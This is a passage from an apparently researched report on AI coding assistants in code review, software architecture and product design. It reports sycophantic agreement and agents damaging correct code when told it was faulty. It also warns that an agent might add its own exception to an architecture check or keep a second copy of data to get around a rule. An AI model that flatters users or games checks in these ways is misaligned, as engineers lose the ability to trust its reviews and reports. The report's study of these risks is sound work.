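The highest figures come from the most generous definition. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. They can also accept a comment and leave the discussion open, as they had in 114 of the 470 open discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. The figure for CodeRabbit leaves out the roughly 91% of its comments that nobody answered, though developers may have acted on some of them without replying.

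Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, explains how a fault can remain after a review comment is closed. Suppose a reviewer notices that a program accepts an order for −3 items. The programmer blocks negative numbers and closes the comment, but the program still accepts an order for zero. Even a complete fix can stop working when someone later edits another part of the program. A team can guard against both problems by turning each accepted comment into a test that covers the whole fault (here, zero as well as negative numbers) and running it after every change.

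Both studies that included human reviewers found that authors acted on human comments far more often than on AI comments. Part of this gap may be social, since it is easier to ignore a bot than a colleague whose approval you need. But people and AI also write different kinds of comments. In Zhong and colleagues' data, over 95% of AI comments proposed improvements or reported defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something.

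### False alarms and missed faults

Developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments they answered. In 43.3% of these rejections, the reported fault didn't exist, so about a quarter of answered comments were false alarms. In another 23.7%, the developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose, for example by leaving error handling out of a prototype. The data end in September 2025, and acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

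Current models make far fewer mistakes on short programs with clear requirements. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. The models missed about 1% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

When Farrag also asked the models for an explanation and a fix, wrong rejections rose to 5.9%. But when the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. For most engineers, the fixes are probably worth the extra wrong rejections.

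Farrag repeated an earlier experiment that had found many more false alarms. Part of the difference arose because the original answer key labelled some faulty programs as correct. Further checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's own audit of the labels. An engineer shouldn't dismiss an AI comment just because the code passes its tests.

Real changes are harder to review because they depend on other files and on unwritten expectations. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested older models on real changes. The best overall score was 19%, on a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems found. Its analysis of false alarms found that the tools had difficulty identifying what the developer intended and how the project worked.

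### How much an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good reviewer can be wrong in half of its alarms, because most changes are sound. Suppose a team has 40 changes to review and 8 of them are flawed. The reviewer catches 75% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 25.6 | 27.6 |
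| **Total** | **8** | **32** | **40** |

The reviewer is right in 6 of its 12.4 alarms, or about 48%. In general,

*share of alarms that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f),*

where *p* is the share of changes that are flawed, *c* is the share of flawed changes the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of sound changes it wrongly flags.

When this reviewer flags a change, the chance that the change is flawed rises from 20% to 48%. That is high enough to justify looking at the change, but not letting an agent "fix" it automatically. If the reviewer doesn't flag the change, the chance falls to about 7%. A team might accept that risk for the colour of a button, but not for the code that charges customers.

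If the authors get better and only 4 of the 40 changes are flawed, 29% of the alarms will be right. The reviewer will seem worse, and people may start ignoring it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

If 10 in every 100 programs were faulty, then at Farrag's measured rates about 75% of alarms would be right when the models give only a verdict, and about 65% when they also give an explanation and a fix. False alarm rates can vary a lot between models. Farrag describes another 2026 test, by Mahmud, in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

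A team can estimate how often the assistant catches problems and how often it raises false alarms by having it review 20 of the team's old changes that later caused problems and 20 that didn't, without revealing which are which. Forty changes give only a rough estimate, but it will be more relevant than a score from somebody else's code.

### When the assistant agrees too easily

Farrag cites 2023 research on assistants' tendency to agree with the premise of a request. Farrag also cites a 2026 study by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work when told it was faulty. Asking "Does my plan look good?" therefore invites approval, and asking "Where is the bug?" may lead the assistant to invent one. It is better to ask whether the plan meets its stated constraints and to say that "yes" is an acceptable answer.

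The engineer can test whether the assistant agrees too readily by asking about the weekly email in two separate conversations, saying in one that they prefer the simple program and in the other that they prefer the queue. If the assistant recommends the stated preference both times, its recommendation is no evidence of which design is better.

The assistant's specific objections may still be useful, because whether a restart sends duplicate emails doesn't depend on what the engineer wanted to hear. This is another reason to ask for objections and ignore the overall verdict.

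### Advice that would fit any change

Some AI review comments are too general to be right or wrong. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined comments by ChatGPT that matched nothing a human reviewer had written. About 43% made meaningful points that the human reviewers had missed, 32% were generic, such as requests to double-check the change, and the other 25% weren't meaningful.

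Tools that attach comments to particular lines seem to make fewer vague comments. In Sun and colleagues' data, 18% and 25% of comments from two tools that reviewed whole files were too general to act on, compared with 2% and 7% from two tools that commented on specific passages. The tools also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. An engineer can get some of the same benefit by asking the assistant to support each objection with a line, an input or a sequence of events, and dropping any objection that has none.

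In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of respondents had used or seen reusable instructions that tell the AI what a particular team expects from a review. To filter comments instead, Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. The best scored 76% on the same kind of measure as SWR-Bench. A filter like this could save a lot of reading, but it learns what developers reject, and they sometimes reject correct comments.

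### When one model writes and reviews

A model that gets a requirement wrong when writing code may well get it wrong again when reviewing that code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 review conversations in which an agent commented on agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code and reviewed it. They didn't measure whether these reviews missed more faults.

Suppose the invented team with 40 changes adds a second reviewer with the same accuracy. If the two make mistakes independently, together they will catch an average of 7.5 of the 8 flawed changes, up from 6, but false alarms will rise from 6.4 to about 11.5. If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, it will add nothing. Two runs of one model probably fall in between. Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that extra passes sometimes found the same issues again, although survey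 respondents still rated multiple passes or agents as helpful.

Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, and so should giving the reviewer the original request but not the conversation in which the agent wrote the code. Running the code against a correct test is better still, because the result doesn't depend on how the model reads the requirement. Farrag describes a 2026 experiment by Guo and colleagues in which five of six AI reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes when they saw official test results instead of unchecked evidence. In a different study, just telling two models that all the tests had passed made no significant difference. Finding vulnerabilities needs further checks, because an attacker will try inputs that ordinary tests leave out.

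### When approval is a formality

A human reviewer is supposed to catch what the assistant misses. The software consultancy Thoughtworks calls it *human-in-the-loop theater* when a person approves an agent's work without really checking it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

In the same survey, 78% of reviewers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made it worse. But after relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient. Also, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

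People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, probably because those with the most to review are the most likely to try it.

It is unclear whether human checking is weakening overall. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written changes that public projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

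Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Review counts don't measure how carefully anyone read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automation.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from October and November 2024 in which reviews took 5.5% longer when a tool showed AI-written fixes to reviewers as well as to the code's authors. Reviewers felt they had to check the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes for reviewers and showed them only to authors. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether reviewers caught more faults.

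The evidence for other remedies comes from developers' opinions. Among measures that don't depend on AI reviewers, respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues most often found it helpful to expect authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came a close second. Respondents offered no effective strategy against relying too much on AI.

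A few habits might help reviewers, though nobody has shown that they do. The reviewer can read the change and note their main concern before opening the AI's comments. They can ask the author to explain one decision without consulting the assistant. When they approve a change, they can also write down what they checked, such as "restarted the email program halfway through and got no duplicates", because a reviewer with nothing to write probably hasn't reviewed the change.

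Organisations disagree about whether people need to review every change. Newman and colleagues mention guidelines from the open-source organisations Debian and OWASP that require human review of every change, and a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. For low-risk changes that tests cover well, a team could reasonably rely on the tests and an AI reviewer, as long as a named person is responsible for that policy. This would leave reviewers more time for the changes that need them, and it is more honest than asking someone to approve 30 changes a day without reading them.

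## Deciding the architecture

Architecture concerns how the parts of a system fit together, so a team can review each change separately, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a system that is hard to modify. Lalit Maganti's SQLite tools, released as syntaqlite, are a useful case because Maganti built them twice. An agent chose most of the design the first time, and Maganti chose all of it the second time.

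### One project, built twice

At Google, Maganti maintains a query language that is nearly the same as SQLite's. SQLite has no formal specification for parsing its language, so anyone who wants to build an accurate parser has to work out the rules from SQLite's dense source code. For eight years, building one had seemed too hard and tedious for a spare-time project.

In January 2026 Maganti handed almost all of the design and all of the coding to Claude Code. By the end of the month Maganti had a working parser in C, Python scripts that extracted it from SQLite's source, a formatter, and a web page for trying them out. Then Maganti read the code closely. *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* calls it "complete spaghetti". Functions were in random files, a few files ran to several thousand lines, and Maganti didn't understand large parts of the extraction scripts. The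 code solved the immediate problem but was too fragile to build on.

Maganti threw it away and started again, mostly in Rust. This time Maganti settled the design before the agent wrote anything, reviewed every change, fixed problems as they appeared and set up automatic checks on the agent's output. The core features came together in February, and Maganti released version 0.1 in mid-March, after about 250 hours of work in total.

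The first month's work was useful as a prototype. It proved that the extraction approach worked, produced more than 500 tests, and got the project started, since Maganti finds it much easier to tear up a concrete design than to think one up from nothing. But it took a month of evenings and weekends, and Maganti believes that making the hard decisions earlier would have led to the right architecture much faster. Reading the code after one week instead of four would probably have saved much of that month.

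The two versions aren't a fair test of who should design software, because the second had a month's lessons, a set of tests and a more suitable language behind it. It might have turned out better even with the agent still in charge. Willison (2026) concludes from Maganti's account that the agent was good at low-level details but didn't produce a coherent high-level architecture. That is a fair description of what happened in January, but one project can't show how often it happens.

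### Whether sound parts make a sound whole

Maganti argues that a function usually has a right answer, but getting every function right doesn't guarantee a good architecture, because architecture depends on how all the functions interact.

Suppose the recipe website's recipe page, weekly email, list of popular recipes and reader profiles all read the stored likes directly. An alternative design would have one part of the system manage the likes and supply totals to the other features. The original features would pass the same tests under either design. But if the company later decides to stop counting likes from closed accounts, an engineer working with the first design has to change all four features, and if they miss one, the site will show two different totals for the same recipe. With the alternative, the engineer only has to change the part that manages the likes.

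The problem also grows faster than the system. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could depend on each other, which is 10 pairs for 5 parts and 190 for 20. A design that causes no trouble in the first month can therefore become very hard to follow by the sixth.

Well-written components can still add up to a poorly designed system, whether people or agents write them. It is less clear whether agents cause this more often than people do.

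### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it in later stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it later.

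Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion. A function's weight is the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a 100-line function with 20 paths weighs 20 × 10 = 200. Ten 9-line functions with 2 paths each weigh 2 × 3 = 6 apiece, or 60 together. If a program consists of these 11 functions, its erosion is 200 ÷ 260, or 77%.

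Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the model kept adding branches instead of splitting it up. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and it rose in 53% of those projects. No agent solved any problem completely. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages.

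Better instructions helped at the start. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But with most models the code still got worse from stage to stage, and the share of stages at which GPT 5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT 5.5 had the lowest erosion of the 15 models, but Opus 4.7 had slightly more than Opus 4.5.

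Nobody reviewed the agents' code between stages, and each stage began without any memory of the previous conversation, so the experiment resembles Maganti's January more than a team that supervises its agents. The comparison with human projects is also uneven, because one stage can add a large feature to a small program, while one change to an established project usually affects much less of it. Erosion also describes complexity inside functions, which is related to architecture but not the same.

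Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared human and agent code more directly. They took real programming tasks, removed the bodies of some existing functions and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the original tests. Then an agent attempted the same follow-on task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent-written code.

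The experiment tested four models on each of four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer follow-on tasks when they built on agent code, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. They solved more in three combinations, and one showed no difference. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for refactoring, which depends more on how the code is organised.

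The usual measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which tasks would go wrong. Small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted this better. This supports Maganti's point, since two versions can pass the same tests and still differ in how well they support the next change. But the agents rewrote only a few functions inside an architecture that people had designed. The human code may have had an unfair advantage, because its developers wrote the tests for the follow-on task with their own version in mind. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all well behind the best models available in December 2026.

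### Projects that adopted agents

Results from real projects are milder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. On average, the complexity of their code rose by 41.6% and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30.3%, compared with what would have happened without Cursor. The projects clearly produced code faster only in the first two months. Some of the added complexity may come from the larger amount of code, since the projects also added 28.6% more lines.

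Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar projects that hadn't, over 13 months each. A program counted architectural smells, which are patterns that tend to make a system hard to change. One example is a circular dependency, in which two parts each need the other, so nobody can change or test either one alone.

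After adoption, the amount of code grew by 12.8%, but the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, 95% interval about −8% to +11%). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines. A team tracking only that ratio would wrongly conclude that its architecture was improving.

Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within each part while respecting the boundaries between parts. They didn't test this, but it would explain why the two studies' results conflict. It also fits *SlopCodeBench*, where the agents had no boundaries to respect. If this is right, agents are better at keeping to an architecture than at creating one. However, the Java study followed only established projects, and for only six months after adoption, so it can't show what happens when an agent designs a new system.

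### Who maintains the result

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found that using an AI assistant did no harm to later maintenance. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned to extend the resulting code without AI. This second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they inherited had been written with AI. This is good evidence about single features in an existing system. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and an assistant has few chances to damage an architecture when adding a single feature.

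Later evidence from public projects is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 proposed changes and followed the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents differed more from one another than they did from people.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows how unreliable such comparisons can be. In one project, people later modified 17% of the lines that an agent had written under supervision and 93% of the lines that humans had written. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. The study also found that people make almost nine in ten of the later changes to agents' code, so even if an agent designs a system, people will probably have to work with the design.

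Project maintainers often reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. (They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged.) Some rejected fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

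The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not respond to feedback. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers were mostly judging whether small changes fitted an existing design.

### When refactoring is cheap

Maganti also kept putting off difficult design decisions because an agent can reorganise thousands of lines in minutes. In the meantime the code stayed confusing, which made the decisions harder to think about.

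Fast refactoring reduces only part of the work of changing a design decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes two minutes to move one feature to a new way of storing likes, and an engineer takes fifteen minutes to check the result. Checking four features would take the engineer an hour and checking forty would take ten hours, even with a faster agent. Refactoring also can't recover information that nobody saved, such as who gave each like.

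Putting off a decision can still be sensible when the engineer can name the fact they are waiting for. The team sending the weekly email had good reason to leave out a queue service until the site sends several kinds of email, because the team will know more by then about what it needs. Maganti seems to have delayed decisions without being able to name such a fact.

Refactoring itself wasn't the problem. In the second version, Maganti stopped after every large batch of generated code to ask whether it was ugly. Sometimes the agent could tidy it up by itself. Other times Maganti saw a larger reorganisation the agent had missed and described it for the agent to carry out.

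The 500 tests had a similar effect, since they were reassuring but covered only the cases somebody had thought of. Several times in January, Maganti came up with a new test case and realised that the design of a whole component was wrong. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests looking for awkward cases before building on a design.

### Reasons that the code doesn't record

Maganti can remember how a design felt to use, how it changed over several years and why the team reversed some of its decisions. An agent works from the current code, and without that history it may repeat an old mistake. For example, an agent that reads the weekly email program may well suggest the queue service again, because nothing in the code shows why the team rejected it.

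A team can get much of the benefit of writing down the reasons for its design decisions by recording only the few that would be hardest to reverse. Maganti doubts that written reasons are enough, and raises good objections to recording everything. Doing so takes a lot of time, and no automatic check can confirm that the notes captured what mattered. It is also hard to know which notes are relevant, since a decision about one part may affect another that the agent isn't looking at.

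Many projects keep a file of instructions that agents read at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked such files in 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that about 98% of statements about file and folder locations were correct. Rules about which parts of the code may use which other parts were less reliable. Of 184 rules, at least 33 were untrue when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed untrue.

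In 26 of the 33 cases, the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. The teams seem to have described the architecture they wanted without marking it as a goal. One file barred agents from using a library in business code that already used it in 107 places. A new colleague would probably ask about the conflict, but an agent has to choose between following the instruction and following the existing code.

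Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 later changes to the code the rules covered. The rate was 0.29% for changes made with an agent and 0.16% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Written rules may therefore work fairly well for new code, although the study can't show that the files caused people and agents to follow the rules. However, Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason.

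### Knowing every pattern

In *Every Trick in the Book*, Calçado (2026) agrees that models can draw on practically every published design pattern, but isn't convinced by some engineers' conclusion that few people can therefore design software better than a model. Books on software design contradict one another. A model may be able to describe every documented way to connect a program to a database, but it still has to choose the right one for the program at hand.

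According to Calçado, models usually copy whatever pattern they find in the existing code, which may be one the team has spent years trying to remove. If they find no pattern, they tend to write the simplest thing that works. For example, an agent that needs to fetch a web page may use the language's basic function because it hasn't opened the folder containing the team's safer one. At other times, models write something far too elaborate to handle needs that never arise.

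This differs from Maganti's explanation because Calçado's examples are mostly about missing information, which a team can supply. Calçado describes the instructions engineers leave for agents as taste in a form agents can act on, and has built tools that learn a team's preferences from its past reviews. Better instructions should eventually solve the problem if missing information is all that causes it, but some of what an architect needs to know, such as what the company will want in two years, isn't written anywhere.

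Without such guidance, the design may depend on how the prompt happens to be worded. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing only a prompt's wording led agents to structure systems differently for the same task. In the paper's own experiment, prompting affected the structure of only one of two architectures, so an existing architecture can limit how much the wording matters.

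### How experienced developers divide the work

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 experienced developers using agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design of what they were building, and the other two were only fixing faults. Most wrote their own plans. Two revised a plan an agent had drafted, and one had an agent polish a plan they had written. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

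Huang and colleagues also counted how many survey answers described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Brainstorming | 11 | 5 |
| High-level planning, such as the architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Complex refactoring or improving the architecture | 1 | 4 |
| Choosing technologies | 1 | 4 |
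| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

These are counts of what people chose to mention, and some rows are very small. They also record the opinions of people using models like Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, not measured results. But Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through AI projects on GitHub, and on average they enjoyed working with agents, so they weren't sceptics. The preference has also outlasted those models. A year later, most of the agent users Ververs and colleagues surveyed still wanted a person to decide when and why to refactor.

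Thirteen answers favoured using agents for high-level planning. Some of these developers described long conversations in which the agent challenged their ideas, which left the decision with the developer. Developers therefore disagree less about using agents for architecture than it looks from the table.

### When early mistakes cost less

The best argument against this caution is that architecture matters because it is hard to change, and agents are making it easier. The break-even calculation for delegating work shows how easy changing a design would have to become before delegating it was the better choice. In the invented example, delegating the design took 44 hours on average, compared with 16 for doing it oneself, mainly because a faulty design took 200 hours to replace.

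If agents cut the time needed to replace the design to 40 hours, delegation takes 4 hours of prompting and checking, plus a 20% chance of losing another 40. That averages 12 hours, which makes delegation the better choice. It remains better as long as replacing the design takes less than 60 hours, and a strong agent can probably already manage that for a small internal tool. Replacement is harder when the system holds years of data or other companies' software depends on it, because people have to plan the move, check it and persuade others to change. A rewrite improves the design only if somebody knows what was wrong with the old one.

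*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The team began with three engineers and estimates that the work took a tenth of the usual time. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

The team did set the architecture, however, dividing each area of the product into fixed layers that could depend on one another in only one direction. The agent wrote automatic checks that rejected any code breaking these rules, and the error messages included instructions for fixing it. The team also kept its plans and decisions alongside the code, where agents could read them. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the beginning.

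Even so, the agent copied poor patterns it found in the code. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, until they wrote down their standards and had agents check regularly for violations. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain software, and that its account includes little about checking whether the product does what it should. Böckeler adds that the team could trust its agents more because it had restricted what they could build. An older system with inconsistent code might produce so many warnings that adding similar checks wouldn't be worth the effort.

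OpenAI's experience is good evidence that people don't need to write or read every line to keep a large system in order, at least for five months. It is weaker evidence that an agent can choose the architecture, because people set the rules that kept this system in order.

### Choosing, recording and enforcing boundaries

An engineer can start by listing the decisions that would be hardest to reverse a year from now. These usually include what data the system keeps, which part of the system owns it, and what outsiders will depend on. The agent can make most of the other choices.

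For each decision on the list, the engineer writes down a few changes that might happen in the next two years and counts how many parts of the system each would affect. The assistant can suggest designs and possible changes, and it can search the code to do the counting, but the engineer has to estimate how likely each change is. Here is an invented example for the recipe website's likes.

| Possible change | Chance | Parts affected if every feature reads the likes | Parts affected if one part owns them |
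|---|---|---|---|
| Stop counting likes from closed accounts | 60% | 4 | 1 |
| Move the likes to a different database | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| Show something new about likes on the recipe page | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected number of parts** | | **4.4** | **2.5** |

Giving the likes to one part looks better. But if the first two changes each had only a 10% chance, the totals would be 1.6 and 1.8, and the simpler design would be better. The engineer still has to decide, but the arithmetic shows which guess the decision depends on, so the engineer can ask the people likely to know.

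The engineer first has the agent build one feature that passes through every part, then tries a few awkward cases before the agent builds the rest. To test the likes, they might have a reader like a recipe and then close their account, or have an author delete a recipe and then restore it. If a case doesn't fit the design, changing the design is still quick.

The engineer then records the decision in a few lines, next to the code:

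> Only the code that handles likes may read or change the stored likes, because we expect to change which likes count. We rejected letting each feature read them directly, although that would be simpler today. The weekly email is an exception and still reads them directly, but we will move it by 1 March. We will reconsider this rule if the recipe page becomes too slow.

If a team records the exception to an architectural decision, an agent can identify which existing code it shouldn't copy. Recording the rejected option and the reason makes it less likely that somebody will reverse the decision by accident. If the team is putting a decision off, it can record that too, with the fact it is waiting for and a date.

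Next, the engineer has the agent turn the rule into an automatic check that runs on every change. Tools such as ArchUnit, for Java, can reject code that uses a part it shouldn't. The engineer should run the check on the existing code first, since some of it may already break the rule. The check can allow the listed exceptions, but only a person should be able to add new ones, or an agent might get its change accepted by adding an exception for it. As in OpenAI's project, the error message should include the fix, such as "ask the likes part for this total".

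A check like this catches only some violations. Ghimire and Damian examined 40 rules that their checker had reported as intact and found violations of 5 of them. An agent could also obey the rule while defeating its purpose, for instance by keeping a second copy of the likes elsewhere. So after each large batch of work, the engineer can ask the agent to list every new connection between parts, kind of stored data and outside service. The engineer can then compare the list with the code and decide whether to keep each addition.

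Several signs suggest that nobody is deciding the architecture any more. Small features start to require changes in many parts of the code, one file keeps growing, the list of exceptions gets longer every month, or no engineer on the team can draw the main parts and their connections from memory. A team that notices these signs should stop adding features until somebody has read the code and made the overdue decisions, as Maganti did after a month.

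## Deciding what the product should do and how it should feel to use

A system can have a sound architecture and still annoy its users, or solve a problem that nobody has. Avoiding this takes product taste, but the word "taste" doesn't tell an engineer what to do. *On Product Judgment*, an essay about what people still contribute to product development, argues that the word comes up so often because it is vague enough to avoid scrutiny. The separate decisions that people mean by it are easier to examine. Some of them might look like this for the recipe website's saved recipes.

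| Decision | Example | What readers' behaviour can show | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem to solve | Finding last week's recipe, or thanking the cook | How often readers search for an old recipe and give up | Whether readers or cooks matter more this year |
| What to leave out | Folders for saved recipes | How many readers have saved too many to scan | How much clutter the other readers should put up with |
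| What the default is | The weekly email is on or off | How many readers unsubscribe | Whether to email people who never asked for it |
| How an error reads | A reader presses "save" without a connection | Whether readers know what to do next | How much to explain |
| What an API is like to use | Other companies' programs save recipes | Which mistakes programmers make at first | Whether to favour beginners or experts |

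An assistant can gather much of this evidence, for example by counting abandoned searches. But even with perfect evidence about unsubscribing, the team would have to judge whether it is fair to email people who never asked for emails.

### Repairing an API by hand

Maganti's agent could not use tests to check whether the public API of the SQLite tools was pleasant to use. By early March 2026, Maganti was reviewing every change, but still had to spend several days shortly before the release repairing what *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* calls a "total mess".

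Suppose an agent writes a function for saving recipes that other programmers call as `save(4127, 88, true, false)`. The function passes every test, but nobody reading that line can tell what `true` and `false` mean, and a programmer who swaps them might notify all of a user's friends by mistake. A call like `save(recipe, notify_friends=False)` is much harder to get wrong.

An automatic test won't catch this, but a team can by giving the API to three programmers who have never seen it, asking each to write a small program, and watching where they hesitate or guess wrong. The team should do this before the release, because any later improvement to the API may break somebody's program.

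On the same project, though, the agent also left Maganti more energy to think about a newcomer's experience because it wrote most of the code. That included which error messages would help someone fix a query, how formatted queries should look by default, and whether the command-line options made sense.

### When extra features are clutter

Maganti's extras, such as the editor extensions and a way to use the tools from Python, are good additions because people who don't need them hardly notice them. Someone who never opens VS Code will never see the VS Code extension, but every reader of the recipe page will see a new button there.

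Suppose a "shopping list" button saves 20 seconds each for 4 readers in every 100, and the other 96 each take one second to look past it. The button then wastes more time than it saves, 96 seconds against 80. If the team moves it into a menu, the 4 readers might save only 15 seconds each, but the others lose nothing, so the feature becomes worth having. This calculation stays the same even if an agent can build the button in ten minutes.

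A team can judge a proposed feature by asking whether it would keep the feature if it already existed, given who would use it, who would have to ignore it and who would maintain it. This is more useful than asking whether the feature would be worth a week's work, which is now too strict a test because it would have ruled out most of Maganti's extras.

Building more software hasn't led people to use much more of it. The number of new apps in Apple's store doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000, while downloads rose by 2%, according to *'Vibecoded' apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (The Star, 2026). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also reports flat app usage, though it estimates that successive coding tools raised developers' commits by a cumulative 180%.

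These totals don't prove the new apps are bad. People have limited time for apps, and an app that 200 people love barely affects the total. But the effort spent building an app doesn't reliably predict how many people will want it. The Star describes Marco Pérez, an engineer who spent seven weeks on a news app that got 1,300 downloads, then about a week on a scrapbook app that got 20,000.

### Whether taste will stay scarce

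Many engineers think choosing well is now the hard part. Canatselis (2026), in *Taste Is the New Technical Skill*, describes friends who build working apps in a weekend, most of which feel the same, down to the sign-up pages that ask for an email address before users have a reason to care. Canatselis thinks people are confusing "can I build this?" with "should I build this?"

Russo (2026), who leads engineers at the video software company HeyGen, reports something similar in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*. Russo no longer writes code by hand, which leaves more time for product direction. Paxton argues on economic grounds that knowing what is good becomes more valuable as carrying out a plan gets cheaper.

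*Taste Is Not a Moat*, an essay by an engineer who has handed more and more design work to AI, agrees that taste matters but doubts that it will remain an advantage. A person's taste is valuable only to the extent that it beats a model's default output, which keeps improving. People can also teach a model their taste. The essay suggests asking the assistant for two options at a time, choosing one and explaining why. After 10 to 15 rounds, the assistant writes a one-page summary of the person's preferences to use in later work. Platforms such as TikTok learn what people like from millions of swipes, without needing any single user to have good taste.

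Will Larson predicts in *judgment is all you need* that publishers will package engineers' judgement as "skills" (sets of instructions that coding agents can load), leaving creativity as the next constraint.

Ewerlöf rejects the idea that engineering is now about taste, because it assumes that coding is solved. He argues that most of the cost of software comes from maintenance, reliability, security and similar work, and that engineers can't be responsible for a system they don't understand. A team might know exactly how saving a recipe should feel and still lose everyone's recipes when a database fails. This is a good reason not to reduce engineering to taste, but whether models can learn taste is a separate, partly empirical question.

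### Learning taste from examples

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) describes a method for teaching taste to a model. The method turns designers' rankings, comments and sketches into pairs of better and worse designs. One model learns from these pairs to score designs, and its scores guide the training of another model that generates designs.

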